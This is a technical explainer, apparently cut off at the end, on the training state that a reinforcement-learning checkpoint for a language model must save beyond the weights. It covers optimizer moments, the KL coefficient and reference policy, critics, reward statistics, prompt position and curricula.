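# What a reinforcement-learning checkpoint must contain beyond model weights

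## How a reinforcement-learning run works and what it means to resume one

A checkpoint is a copy of a training run's state, saved to disk during the run. Training a large language model can take weeks on many machines, and machines fail, so developers save checkpoints at intervals and restart from the last good one. They also use checkpoints to test, publish or deploy a model, which requires only the weights. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how likely the model is to produce each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) after a given text. A file that holds only weights is an *export checkpoint*. A *recovery checkpoint* also holds whatever else the run needs to continue, and how much that is depends on the training method.

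Reinforcement learning needs more in a checkpoint than other kinds of training do. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers usually apply it late, to a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and from example answers. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a recent example of a model whose reasoning comes partly from reinforcement learning.

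### One training step

The language model being trained is called the *policy*. Each training step begins when the software draws a batch of prompts from a prepared set. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) drew its prompts from about 144,000 mathematics questions. The policy then responds to each prompt, usually several times (64 in *DeepSeekMath*). Each response is called a *rollout*. If the model is learning to use tools, a rollout is a whole episode of model calls, commands and results. Rollouts for the same prompt differ because the software picks each token at random, weighted by the policy's probabilities.

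Next a *reward source* scores every rollout. This may be a reward model trained on human preferences, a language model acting as judge, or code that checks the answer. The software converts the score into an *advantage*, the amount by which the rollout beat expectations for its prompt, and the two best-known algorithms get the expectation from different places. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, used a *critic*, a second network that learns during the run to predict rewards. Their method goes by the name PPO. For language models the critic is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive. DeepSeekMath's algorithm, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, has no critic and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt:

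advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If the policy gives four answers to one question, two right (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0), the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the question provides no learning signal.

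An *optimizer*, the procedure that turns advantages into changes of weights, then makes the tokens of good rollouts more probable and those of bad ones less so. To limit these changes, PPO and GRPO both divide each token's current probability by its probability when the policy generated it, and remove the incentive to push that ratio beyond a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues' method had an average normalised score of 0.82 with that band and −0.39 with no restraint. The ratio's denominator comes from weights that the optimizer may since have overwritten, which matters when saving a run.

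The step ends when the new weights reach the machines that generate text. Many systems keep generation and training on separate groups of GPUs. *When Shards Fly* (2026) describes the simplest arrangement, in which generation pauses while the new weights overwrite the old. A rollout's *policy version* is the number of the update that produced the weights used to generate it.

### The penalty for drifting

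A policy trained only to maximize reward can learn behavior nobody wanted. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) rewarded a model for continuing passages with positive sentiment, and expected the text to become incoherent without a constraint. They therefore penalized the policy for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually a frozen earlier copy of the same model.

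The charge rests on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives to response y after prompt x, and ρ(y|x) for the reference policy's probability. Then

KL(π, ρ) = the average of log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] over responses y that the policy generates.

The divergence is zero when the two models agree everywhere and grows as they part. Training aims to maximise

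average reward − β × KL(π, ρ),

where β is the *KL coefficient*. Ziegler and colleagues applied this by subtracting β × log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] from the reward of each rollout. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference policy to give some response, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β at 0.04, DeepSeekMath's value, the response loses about 0.09 of reward. DeepSeekMath put the penalty directly into the quantity that the optimizer works on, leaving the reward alone.

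The penalty keeps the text coherent, preserves some variety in the responses, and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. Some practitioners have nonetheless stopped using it. Hugging Face's open-source *GRPO Trainer* sets β to zero by default, and its documentation cites several recent studies that found the term inessential. A run with β at zero doesn't need a reference policy. In some other runs, β changes during training.

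### Why a small difference matters more here

In supervised training, a model learns to reproduce a fixed set of examples. The dataset and its order determine the next batch. If a restart changes the weights slightly, the model still sees the same examples in the same order, with the same target text for each.

Supervised training can also vary between runs. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that differences this small can cause two runs of the same configuration to produce meaningfully different models.

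In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data, so the disturbance can also spread through that data. A tiny change in a probability can change which token is chosen. The rest of the response then differs and may earn a different reward, which leads to a different update, and the updated policy generates the next batch. Zhang and colleagues note that errors in feedback can affect later learning by the same route. Even without a restart, the generation software and the training software can compute different probabilities from identical weights, because they are optimised for different jobs.

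Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, measured how much rounding can change the results of a run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle with a fixed random seed and data order. They varied only how the software divided each batch for computation, which would make no difference in exact arithmetic. Across six such configurations, the share of puzzles solved ranged from 33% to 46%, and the share of failures the model admitted, which was not part of the reward, ranged from 19% to 85%. All five repeats of a single configuration matched bit for bit, so the spread came from rounding and not from uncontrolled randomness.

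### Synchronous and asynchronous runs

The amount of unfinished work in a run when a checkpoint is saved depends on how the run schedules generation and updates. In *synchronous* training, the policy finishes every rollout in a batch before the optimizer starts, and generation resumes only after the update. A developer who saves between steps therefore has no partially generated responses to store.

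The drawback of synchronous training is that a few rollouts take far longer than the rest, particularly when the model reasons at length or uses tools, and the other machines stand idle until they finish. *Asynchronous* training removes this wait by running generation and optimization at the same time. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most large-scale implementations were still synchronous as of July 2026. Reports on new models, including *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026), increasingly describe asynchronous training.

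Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, describe the asynchronous version as two loops. One loop keeps a list of sequences in progress. When a sequence finishes, the loop moves it to a queue and starts a new prompt in its place, so the list is always full. The other loop takes a batch from the queue, updates the policy and sends out the new weights. In their main experiment, 48 GPUs generated text at a batch size of 64. If the batch size is per GPU, about 3,000 responses were unfinished at any moment, about three times the 1,024 used in each update.

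New weights arrive while those responses are being generated, so a response can begin under one policy version and end under another. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, therefore record a version for every token. They define a rollout's lag as the average number of updates between the version that generated each token and the version in training when the rollout is used. Suppose version 10 generated the first half of a response, version 11 generated the second half, and the trainer uses the response at version 13. The first half is three updates old and the second half is two, so the lag is 2.5 updates. Of that, 0.5 accumulated during generation and 2 while the finished rollout waited.

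A policy learns less from older rollouts. In Li and colleagues' tests, allowing rollouts up to eight updates old slowed early learning more than any stricter limit did. Developers therefore limit the age of rollouts. Motif 3's developers, for example, discarded any rollout more than one update old. The software uses the version numbers to enforce such a limit, so they affect what the policy learns from next.

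### Three standards for a checkpoint

"The run resumed" can mean several things, and a developer who needs one of them may get another.

An *exact resume* produces the same numbers, bit for bit, as a run that never stopped. Matching loss curves are poor evidence for it. A proper test, described in *ZOCheck* (2026) for a different kind of fine-tuning, is to compute a digital fingerprint of all the weights after every step and compare the two runs. Exactness requires software that always does its arithmetic in the same order, which makes it slower. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab obtained 1,000 identical outputs from an 8-billion-parameter model with a slowdown of about 61.5%. The team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, cut the slowdown to about 34% and, with the slime training project, extended the method to fully reproducible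 reinforcement learning. Asynchronous runs are harder to resume exactly because the order in which rollouts finish can depend on the timing of machines, and restoring every random-number generator does not restore that order.

After an *equivalent resume*, a run differs from an uninterrupted one only in the ways that two runs with different random draws would differ. Many developers aim for something close to this. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) restored the saved states of four random-number generators when resuming a GRPO run, but did not force the GPUs to compute in a fixed order. This brings the resumed run close to an exact continuation but does not guarantee one.

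A resumed run can be equivalent to an uninterrupted one and still produce a very different model. Feng and colleagues restored one complete training state at step 150 and continued it ten times, changing only the randomness of later rollouts. In the widest of their eight tests of this kind, the rate of admitted failures at step 300 ranged from 11% to 88%. The typical spread was smaller, with a median standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Equivalence does rule out systematic bias, which a careless restart can easily introduce. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the example of restarting interrupted rollouts from scratch. Short responses are more likely to finish before an interruption, so discarding the unfinished ones biases the data towards short responses. The report calls this "mathematically incorrect". DeepSeek's system instead logs every token as it is generated and continues from there.

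A *traceable run* is one whose records show which reward source, data and settings produced each update. This standard is independent of the other two. Suppose the developers replace the reward model at update 490, and the run crashes after update 500 with 300 scored rollouts waiting. The checkpoint stores each waiting rollout and its score, but not which version of the reward model gave the score. After restarting, the software reads the same scores and computes the same weights for update 501, bit for bit. The resume is exact, but nobody can tell which version scored the rollouts used in that update. If the developers had instead logged every version but lost the optimizer's state, the run would be traceable up to the crash, but they could not resume it faithfully.

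### What has to be saved

To resume a run, a checkpoint must include anything that the next update depends on and that the software cannot recompute from the other saved items and the configuration (the file of settings that launched the run). Under the exact standard, an update depends on anything that can change any bit of its result. The equivalent standard counts only what changes the probabilities of the possible results, so fresh random numbers may replace the old ones.

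In GRPO, a checkpoint can omit the advantages, even though the update needs them, because a few lines of code can recompute them from the scores of a complete group. It must include the probabilities that the policy assigned when it generated a rollout, because newer weights give different values. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) makes this point about its asynchronous system, where each generated segment keeps its original probabilities. At a save point, that system stops issuing new tasks and lets the outstanding ones finish, so there are no half-written responses to save. It then stores the unused rollouts, their version records and the position in the data before it saves the model and the optimizer.

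Whether a checkpoint must include a particular item can depend on the design of the run. If the reference policy stays frozen from the start, the checkpoint doesn't need a copy of it, as long as the configuration names it and the original file is still available. DeepSeekMath also tested a variant that periodically replaced the reference policy with the current policy. In that variant, a restart that loaded the original reference policy after a replacement would penalise drift from the wrong model.

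Generation software also keeps a cache of intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed. DeepSeek's system can rebuild that cache from the logged tokens after a hardware failure. Motif 3's developers kept the existing cache each time new weights arrived, so parts of it came from weights no longer in use. Rebuilding it with the current weights would give different numbers, so an exact resume would require either the cache or the older weights that produced it.

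Saving only what future updates depend on would leave out some entries needed for traceability. For example, once the trainer has used and discarded a rollout, no future update depends on which reward model scored it. But a developer may need that information months later to understand why the policy behaves as it does, and it cannot be recovered from the weights.

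## State in the update rule: optimizer, KL coefficient and reference policy

Besides the latest gradient, each weight update depends on averages of earlier gradients, a learning rate and, depending on the run, a critic, a reward scale, a KL coefficient and a reference policy. If any of these has changed since the run began, restarting with its initial value from the configuration will change the next update.

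### Adam's moments and step counter

Most developers train language models with the optimizer Adam or a close variant, AdamW. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the training objective changes as that weight changes. For every weight, Adam keeps two running averages, known as moments: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. At step t, with gradient g, decay rates a and b, and learning rate α, the update that Ellis, Jackson and colleagues give in *Adam on Local Time* (2024) amounts to

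new m = a × m + (1 − a) × g

new v = b × v + (1 − b) × g²

change in the weight = −α × [new m / (1 − aᵗ)] / √[new v / (1 − bᵗ)]

Software also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The usual decay rates are a = 0.9 and b = 0.999. Because m is divided by the square root of v, a weight with a steady gradient moves by about α per step, regardless of the gradient's size.

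The terms 1 − aᵗ and 1 − bᵗ correct both averages, which start at zero and are therefore too low at first. According to *Adam* (2014), the paper that introduced the optimizer, the initial steps would be much larger without this correction when b is close to 1. After several thousand steps both terms are nearly 1, so the correction has almost no effect.

Now suppose that a restart restores the step counter t but sets the moments to zero. The formula applies almost no correction to averages that have only just started. After one gradient, m is 0.1g and v is 0.001g², so the size of the step is

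α × 0.1|g| / √(0.001g²) = α × 0.1 / 0.0316 ≈ 3.2α.

The gradient cancels out, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by about 3.2 times the learning rate. Ellis and colleagues derive the same figure, √10, for a gradient that suddenly becomes far larger than the stored averages.

Later steps can be larger still, because m approaches its steady value much faster than v does. The table shows the step size, in multiples of the learning rate, for a long run with a constant gradient.

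| Moments after restart | Step counter after restart | 1st step | 12th step |
|---|---|---|---|
| restored | restored | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| zero | restored | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| restored | zero | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| zero | zero | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With a decay rate of 0.999, v needs on the order of 1,000 steps to settle, as *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out. If a restart empties the moments but keeps the old step counter, the update is still 3.2 times the learning rate at the 100th step after the restart and about 1.3 times at the 1,000th.

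Resetting all of Adam's state looks harmless in the table only because the gradient there is constant. If a weight's gradient is noise that is positive as often as negative, most of it cancels in m, and Adam's typical step is only about 0.23 times the learning rate. After a full reset, the first step for that weight equals the learning rate, roughly four times its usual size. If m and v are reset but the old step counter is kept, the first step is about fourteen times its usual size.

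Ellis and colleagues tested deliberate resets of Adam's state on video games. On ten Atari games, agents trained with DQN, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, reached 28.8% of human performance with ordinary Adam. Clearing the moments and counter each time the learning target changed lowered this to 23.5%, while clearing only the counter raised it to 65.7%. With PPO on a survival game, clearing both the moments and counter before each new batch did far worse than ordinary Adam. The moments evidently hold useful information, although these resets recurred throughout training and a crash causes only one reset.

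Losing the optimizer state once may be tolerable. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long GRPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model in which the developers deliberately reset the optimizer several times, usually because validation scores had fallen or stalled, and training then improved again. They replaced the reference policy at the same moments, so the effect of the optimizer reset alone is unknown. Someone who resumes from an export checkpoint, which doesn't contain the optimizer's moment estimates, may reset the optimizer without knowing it.

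### Settings that follow the step count

A constant learning rate, such as the 0.000002 in *Scaling Up RL*, only needs to be saved in the configuration. Many other runs raise the rate at the start or lower it towards the end. If a run lowers the rate linearly from 0.000002 to zero over 1,000 steps, the rate at step 600 should be 0.0000008. Restarting the schedule at that point would make the rate 2.5 times as high. The rate also depends on the planned length of the run. If the developer resumes at step 600 but extends the plan to 2,000 steps, the rate jumps by 75%, to 0.0000014, even though the step count is correct.

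Other settings can depend on the same step count. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run of 10,400 steps in which the limit on response length increased from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at about step 8,200. Accuracy and response length rose sharply at the change. If the run resumed after that point with its counter at zero, the lower limit would apply again and cut off longer responses that the policy had learned to write.

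### The critic

A PPO checkpoint also needs the critic's weights and their optimizer moments. The critic can share the policy's network. For example, *PowerGenie* (2026), which applied PPO to power converter design, added a single linear layer to the policy network to serve as the critic. Saving only the parts of such a model used for generation would omit this layer and barely reduce the file size.

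Research on initializing critics suggests what might happen if a checkpoint omitted the critic. Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Mobile Agent*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to operate phone apps. When they started with a random critic, the policy collapsed immediately. All returns in their tasks lay between 0 and 1, but a random critic can predict values outside that range, and the resulting advantages were wrong. Training the critic for 30 steps with the policy frozen prevented the collapse, as did setting the critic's initial prediction to about 0.1.

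A critic that starts from a trained model, often a copy of the reward model, can also mislead the policy. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) traces a collapse in response length to starting the critic from the reward model: the critic's errors gave earlier tokens higher advantages, so the policy learned to write shorter responses. The paper proposes training the critic against a fixed policy until it converges, then saving it. *VAPO* (2025) uses the same procedure and loads the saved critic in later experiments, so the critic's training starts before the run does.

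*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that the critic's starting point mattered much less. Critics converged to similar results whether they started from a reward model or from a model trained on example answers, and the choice affected only numerical stability early on. The studies that found collapse involved long reasoning or many-step tasks, where the policy depends more heavily on the critic's intermediate estimates. None of these studies removed a critic partway through a run. If a run did lose its critic, Beechey and colleagues' result suggests freezing the policy until a new critic has caught up. The run could then continue safely, but the new critic's errors would differ from the old one's.

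### Running reward statistics

Reward models have no natural scale. One may give most responses scores between −1 and 1, another between −20 and 20. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled their reward model so that its scores had mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the reference policy. The shift and scaling factor stay constant until someone retrains the reward model. A developer can save them or estimate them again from fresh samples, which gives slightly different values.

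Some software instead keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards seen so far and uses them to rescale each new reward. These numbers depend on the whole history of the run, so they belong in the checkpoint. Losing them changes the effective strength of the KL penalty. If the running standard deviation is 4 and a restart sets it to 1, every reward counts four times as much against an unchanged penalty, which shifts the balance between them as much as dividing β by four. The error shrinks as new rewards arrive, and it shrinks faster if the software gives more weight to recent batches. GRPO's usual normalization uses only the rewards in the current group, so it has no running statistics to save.

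### A KL coefficient that changes during the run

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore set a target for the KL divergence and let the software adjust β to approach it:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

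new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

β rises when the policy has drifted beyond the target, so that the penalty pulls it back, and falls when the policy is closer than the target. Because the error is limited, β can change by at most 2% per step.

Current libraries contain a variant with a *horizon*, which controls how quickly β moves. In OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller*, the factor 0.1 becomes n / horizon, where n is a count that the training loop supplies, commonly the batch size. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* also takes an initial coefficient, a target and a horizon. With a batch of 256 and a horizon of 10,000, β changes by at most 0.2 × 256 / 10,000, or about 0.5%, per step.

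Consider a run that starts with β at 0.1 and drifts at least 20% beyond its target for 100 steps. With Ziegler and colleagues' settings, β rises by 2% each time and reaches

0.1 × 1.02¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.72.

The run crashes, and the restart restores the policy and optimizer but takes β from the configuration. The penalty is now about a seventh of its strength before the crash. Even if the error stays at its upper limit, β takes another 100 steps to return to 0.72, or about 388 at the slower rate in the horizon example. If the policy is less than 20% over the target, β takes longer still.

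It is easy to lose the current β when resuming a run. OpenDILab's controller keeps β in one variable and overwrites it at each update. A new controller starts with the configured value, and β stays there unless other code restores the saved one. A bug in the RLlib library once omitted this step. d'Aliberti (2025), in *Source code for maxent_grpo.training.state*, stores the controller's state in a separate file from the optimizer's.

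In practice, β can move much further than in this example. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a run on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in which β ranged from 0.05 to 7.76, with a median of 0.13. Restarting from the median would have been nearly right for much of that run, but too low by a factor of about 60 at the peak. The study's main findings also held with a fixed coefficient, so an adaptive β does not necessarily change an experiment's conclusions, but a checkpoint of the run must still include its current value.

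Some controllers keep more state than β. *Pixelis* (2026) adjusts β using the current error, the accumulated error and the change in error since the previous step. It also smooths the measured KL divergence over time and omits the rate-of-change term for the first 100 steps. An exact resume therefore needs β, the accumulated error, the previous error, the smoothed divergence and the step count. With Pixelis's settings, an accumulated error at its cap of 5 raises β by 25% per step even when the current error is zero. A restart that restored β but cleared the accumulated error would stop that rise immediately.

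### What the wrong coefficient permits

The effect of β on the final policy has an exact form. If training could fully maximize average reward minus β times the KL divergence, then, as Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, derives, the result would be

π*(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) × exp(reward / β),

where ρ is the reference policy. The best policy takes the reference policy's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. For two responses whose rewards differ by 1, the odds of the better-scoring one rise by a factor of exp(1/β). At β = 0.72 that is about 4. At β = 0.1 it is exp(10), or about 22,000.

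Suppose a flawed reward model scores a meaningless response 1 point higher than a good one, and the reference policy produces the meaningless response once for every 1,000 good ones. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.72, the optimal policy would produce it about 4 times for every 1,000 good ones. At β = 0.1, it would produce about 22 meaningless responses for every good one.

Training approaches these limits but may not reach them in a few hundred steps at a low β. The controller also starts raising β again if the policy moves beyond the KL target. But the restart removes most of the restraint when the policy was already drifting, which is why β had risen. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge". It limits how far the policy can exploit a faulty reward but doesn't correct the reward.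 Restoring the right β later doesn't undo the updates made in between, though a stronger penalty may gradually pull the policy back.

### When the coefficient is only configuration

If β is constant, a resumed run can read it from the configuration. Its value still affects results. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported poor results at both 0 and 2, and the best at about 0.01 to 0.02. Recent reasoning runs have used much smaller constants, such as 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1* and 0.0001 in *Scaling Up RL*. Lambert describes a general return from adaptive coefficients to small fixed ones, and notes that Hugging Face's TRL library has deleted its adaptive controller.

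Lambert's 2026 examples of training without a KL penalty include GLM-5, Kimi K3 and the TMax recipe for terminal agents. TMax's developers found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set the coefficient to zero. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), however, GRPO without the penalty collapsed on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. NVIDIA's developers kept the penalty because they started from a model that could already reason, and they suggest that the case for removing it applies mainly to base models.

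Developers can also change a constant by hand during a run. After some of its resets, NVIDIA's team changed the training data, the reward, the number of responses per prompt or the length limit, so the first stage's configuration file would not reproduce the last stage. β can be treated as configuration rather than checkpoint state only if the developer keeps the configuration of every stage and the step at which it took effect.

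Other coefficients can still change during training when β is zero. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes models trained with no KL penalty but with an adaptive bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's choices of tokens are. The bonus coefficient starts at 0, rises by 0.005 whenever entropy is below a target of 0.2 and falls by 0.005 whenever it is above. The software applies the bonus only when entropy is at or below the target. In separate tests with constant coefficients, 0.0001 let entropy fall towards zero, while values of 0.0005 or more eventually made it rise sharply until the model collapsed. Restarting the adaptive coefficient at zero would remove the bonus when the policy might need it. *EntroPIC* (2025) also adjusts an entropy coefficient throughout training, so its current value belongs in the checkpoint for the same reason as an adaptive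 β.

### Which model is the reference policy

The optimal policy depends on the reference policy as well as β, so restoring the wrong reference changes the policy that training is optimizing toward, even if β is correct. The weights alone may not fully define the reference, even when it is a single frozen file. In their experiments on writing style, Ziegler and colleagues used the original model at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens likelier, as the reference policy. The same weights at a temperature of 1 would have given different probabilities and therefore different penalties.

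Many runs replace the reference policy during training. *DeepSeek-R1* copied the latest policy into the reference every 400 steps, so its 10,400 steps were divided into 26 intervals, each with its own reference. If resets follow a fixed schedule, the step count identifies the right copy. NVIDIA's team reset the reference when validation results degraded or stopped improving, so only a record made at the time can show when each reset happened. They reset it because the KL term could come to dominate the training objective as the policy moved away from the reference, leaving little room for further learning.

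In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why resets matter. They prove that a basic policy-gradient algorithm can make the best response exponentially unlikely during training, even while average reward keeps rising. Progress then stalls because the policy almost never produces the response it should learn from. In their example, the starting model needs at most six attempts on average to find the best response. A penalty for moving away from that fixed model doesn't prevent the failure, because the penalty must be weak for the policy to improve enough, and a weak penalty also lets the policy drift. Regular resets allow a strong penalty at every stage while still letting the policy move far in total. The failure appears in a deliberately simple problem with one prompt, and the guarantees for resets cover a simplified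 class of models, so neither result predicts the size of the effect in a real run.

The formula for the optimum shows how much the choice of reference policy can matter. If training reached the optimum before every reset, each stage would multiply the odds of one response over another by exp(reward difference / β). At β = 0.72, five stages would raise the odds of a response that scores 1 point higher by a factor of about 4⁵, or roughly 1,000. If a restart during the fifth stage loaded the original model as the reference, the target for those odds would fall from about 1,000 times their original value to about 4 times, and the KL penalty would push against most of what the policy had learned.

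Skywork's developers saw the KL term pull a policy back towards its reference in a run with no restart error. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with β at 0.001, then began a second stage from the resulting checkpoint but kept the original model as the reference. The KL divergence fell rapidly towards zero, and scores on a mathematics competition barely improved. Partly for this reason, they set β to zero for their released models. Restoring an old reference by mistake during a restart could pull a policy back in the same way, though how strongly would depend on β and on how far the policy had moved.

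Saving a second full set of weights in every checkpoint takes a lot of storage. A developer can instead store a pointer to the earlier checkpoint that serves as the reference, as long as that checkpoint is kept. Training software often deletes old checkpoints to save space, as d'Aliberti's code does once they exceed a set limit. If a run saves every 100 steps, keeps the latest three checkpoints and resets its reference every 400 steps, it will delete the step-400 checkpoint when it saves step 700, even though step 400 is still the reference. The software should therefore keep any checkpoint that a pointer refers to. Saving a fingerprint of the weights with the pointer would also let it check that the file at that location is still the right one.

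The reference can also be implicit. In adapter training, the developer freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights, the adapter. Switching the adapter off restores the original model, so the same copy can serve as the reference without extra memory. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) trained adapters this way, with an adaptive β and a penalty for moving away from the original language model. It discarded runs whose final KL divergence exceeded 20, having found that large values went with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

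An adapter checkpoint may contain only the added weights, in which case resuming requires the exact base model. A different base under the same name changes both the policy and the reference. Developers often merge the adapter into the base before deployment. If someone resumes training from the merged model with a new adapter, switching that adapter off gives the already trained policy instead of the original reference. The measured KL divergence then drops to zero because the reference has been reset, unintentionally and without a record.

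## State in the data stream: prompt position, random numbers and replay buffers

A resumed run can have the right weights, optimizer state, KL coefficient and reference policy and still compute a different update if it trains on different rollouts. The rollouts depend on which prompts come next and on the random numbers used to sample each token. In many current systems, they also include responses that the policy started or finished before the interruption.

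### Prompt position

Training software usually shuffles the prompts, works through the list once, then shuffles again. Each pass is an *epoch*. The *sampler* decides the order, and a data loader fetches the prompts in batches. To resume from the right place, the software needs the current order and the number of prompts already taken from it. The checkpoint can omit the order if the software can recreate it, for example by seeding each shuffle with a fixed number plus the epoch number.

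PyTorch's *Stateful DataLoader* saves the number of batches it has returned and skips that many after a restart. This resumes at the right place only if the sampler produces the same order again. A resumable sampler avoids the problem by saving its own state, which the loader then includes. In an example from PyTorch's *Stateful DataLoader Tutorial*, the sampler saves its position and the state of its random-number generator, and the reloaded sampler returns the same remaining batches as the original. When several worker processes each read a share of a data stream, the tutorial requires the same number of workers after the restart, because each saved position refers to one worker's share. The loader doesn't combine state across *ranks*, the processes (usually one per GPU) that divide up a distributed run, so each rank has to save its own.

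OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.ppo_trainer* instead calculates the prompt position it records by multiplying the step number by the number of prompts per step. This is correct as long as every step takes the same number of prompts.

Many runs don't meet that condition. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, discards prompts whose responses all earn the same reward and draws more until the batch is full. Suppose a run needs 500 useful prompts per step and discards 40% of those it draws. Each step then uses about 833 prompts (500 / 0.6). After 9 steps the run has drawn 7,500 prompts, but multiplying the step number by the batch size gives 4,500. Restarting from there would repeat 3,000 prompts.

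The gap can be larger and less regular. According to NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL*, NeMo RL draws prompts in whole batches, caches the useful ones (those with mixed rewards) until it has enough, and discards any surplus. The example configuration aims for 512 prompts per step and draws 1,536 at a time. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that 34% of prompts had mixed rewards for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 49% for a 4-billion-parameter one. At 34%, a draw of 1,536 would give about 522 useful prompts, so some steps would need one draw and others two. After 100 steps the position would be between 153,600 and 307,200, while the simple formula gives 51,200. A fixed correction factor wouldn't help for long, because the useful share changes as the policy improves.

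The checkpoint should therefore store a count of prompts actually drawn. The trainer may not have this number. Prime Intellect's *Overview* describes a framework in which a separate process, the orchestrator, manages the data, so a checkpoint of the trainer alone would omit the prompt position.

Resuming from the wrong position in the data doesn't always do much damage. The Kempner Institute's *Train state*, which documents pretraining software, says the software's standard training loop doesn't save the data loader's state. A restart may repeat a few batches, which the institute considers harmless to the loss in the long run. A repeated prompt may matter even less in reinforcement learning, since the policy generates new responses to it.

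Frequent restarts are more serious. If one epoch takes five days and the cluster stops every job after one day, a run that always returns to the start of the same order will only ever train on the first fifth of the prompts. Restoring the position but not the order also makes a run repeat some prompts and skip others. If a run stops 60% of the way through one random order and continues from the same point in another, about 24% of the prompts appear twice in that epoch and another 24% don't appear at all. Resumed runs in the verl library had this problem because they always used the first epoch's shuffle, until wlhgtc (2025) proposed a fix.

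### Curricula and per-prompt statistics

A curriculum changes which prompts the policy sees during training. If it follows a fixed schedule, the step count is enough to restore it. Several recent methods instead choose prompts by how well the policy has done on them so far, so the checkpoint should also store those results.

*ReNCE* (2026), for example, permanently removes a prompt once the policy gets more than 80% of its rollouts right. A run restarted with the full prompt set would generate rollouts for mastered prompts until it had removed them all again.

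More depends on the saved results in the method that Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, propose. It generates one response per prompt, so it has no group to compare with. It instead keeps two running counts for every prompt and updates them after each response with reward r, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

new successes = d × successes + r

new failures = d × failures + (1 − r)

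estimated success rate v = successes / (successes + failures)

The factor d reduces the weight of old results in the counts, and reduces it more when the policy has changed more since it last answered that prompt. The software subtracts the estimate v, as the expected reward, from the reward r to get the advantage, r − v, and then normalizes over the batch. It also samples each prompt with a weight proportional to √[v × (1 − v)] + 0.05, which favors prompts that the policy solves about half the time.

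Suppose v is 0.9 for some prompt and a restart resets every estimate to 0.5. The raw advantage of a right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so training reinforces solving an easy problem five times as strongly as it should. A wrong answer gets −0.5 instead of −0.9. The reset also makes all prompts equally likely to be sampled, which removes the curriculum. Xu and Ding set the initial estimates by collecting several responses to each prompt, and a developer who lost the counts could do so again, but would have to generate those rollouts. Saving the counts takes far less compute, and two 8-byte numbers for each of DeepSeekMath's 144,000 prompts take up 2.3 MB. The checkpoint must also include whatever the software uses to measure how far the policy has moved since it last answered each prompt.

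Other methods predict difficulty before generating anything. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) trains its estimator during the run, so the checkpoint must also include the estimator. *ThinkPrior* (2026) starts from difficulty estimates made outside the run and adds the policy's own results. A developer can reload the outside estimates from a file but must save the policy's results in the checkpoint.

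These records also help to explain a finished run. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) investigated why some prompts never improved under GRPO. Those prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 updates per run, against 3.13 for prompts the model learned and 5.26 for easy ones, so a complete lack of usable updates did not explain the failure. The responses in those updates may have contained little worth learning, but the study couldn't test this because the run had not stored their text.

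### Random-number generators

A program's random numbers normally come from a generator that calculates each number from its internal state and then changes that state. The seed sets only the initial state. After a million draws, a generator seeded with 42 is in a different state from one just started with the same seed.

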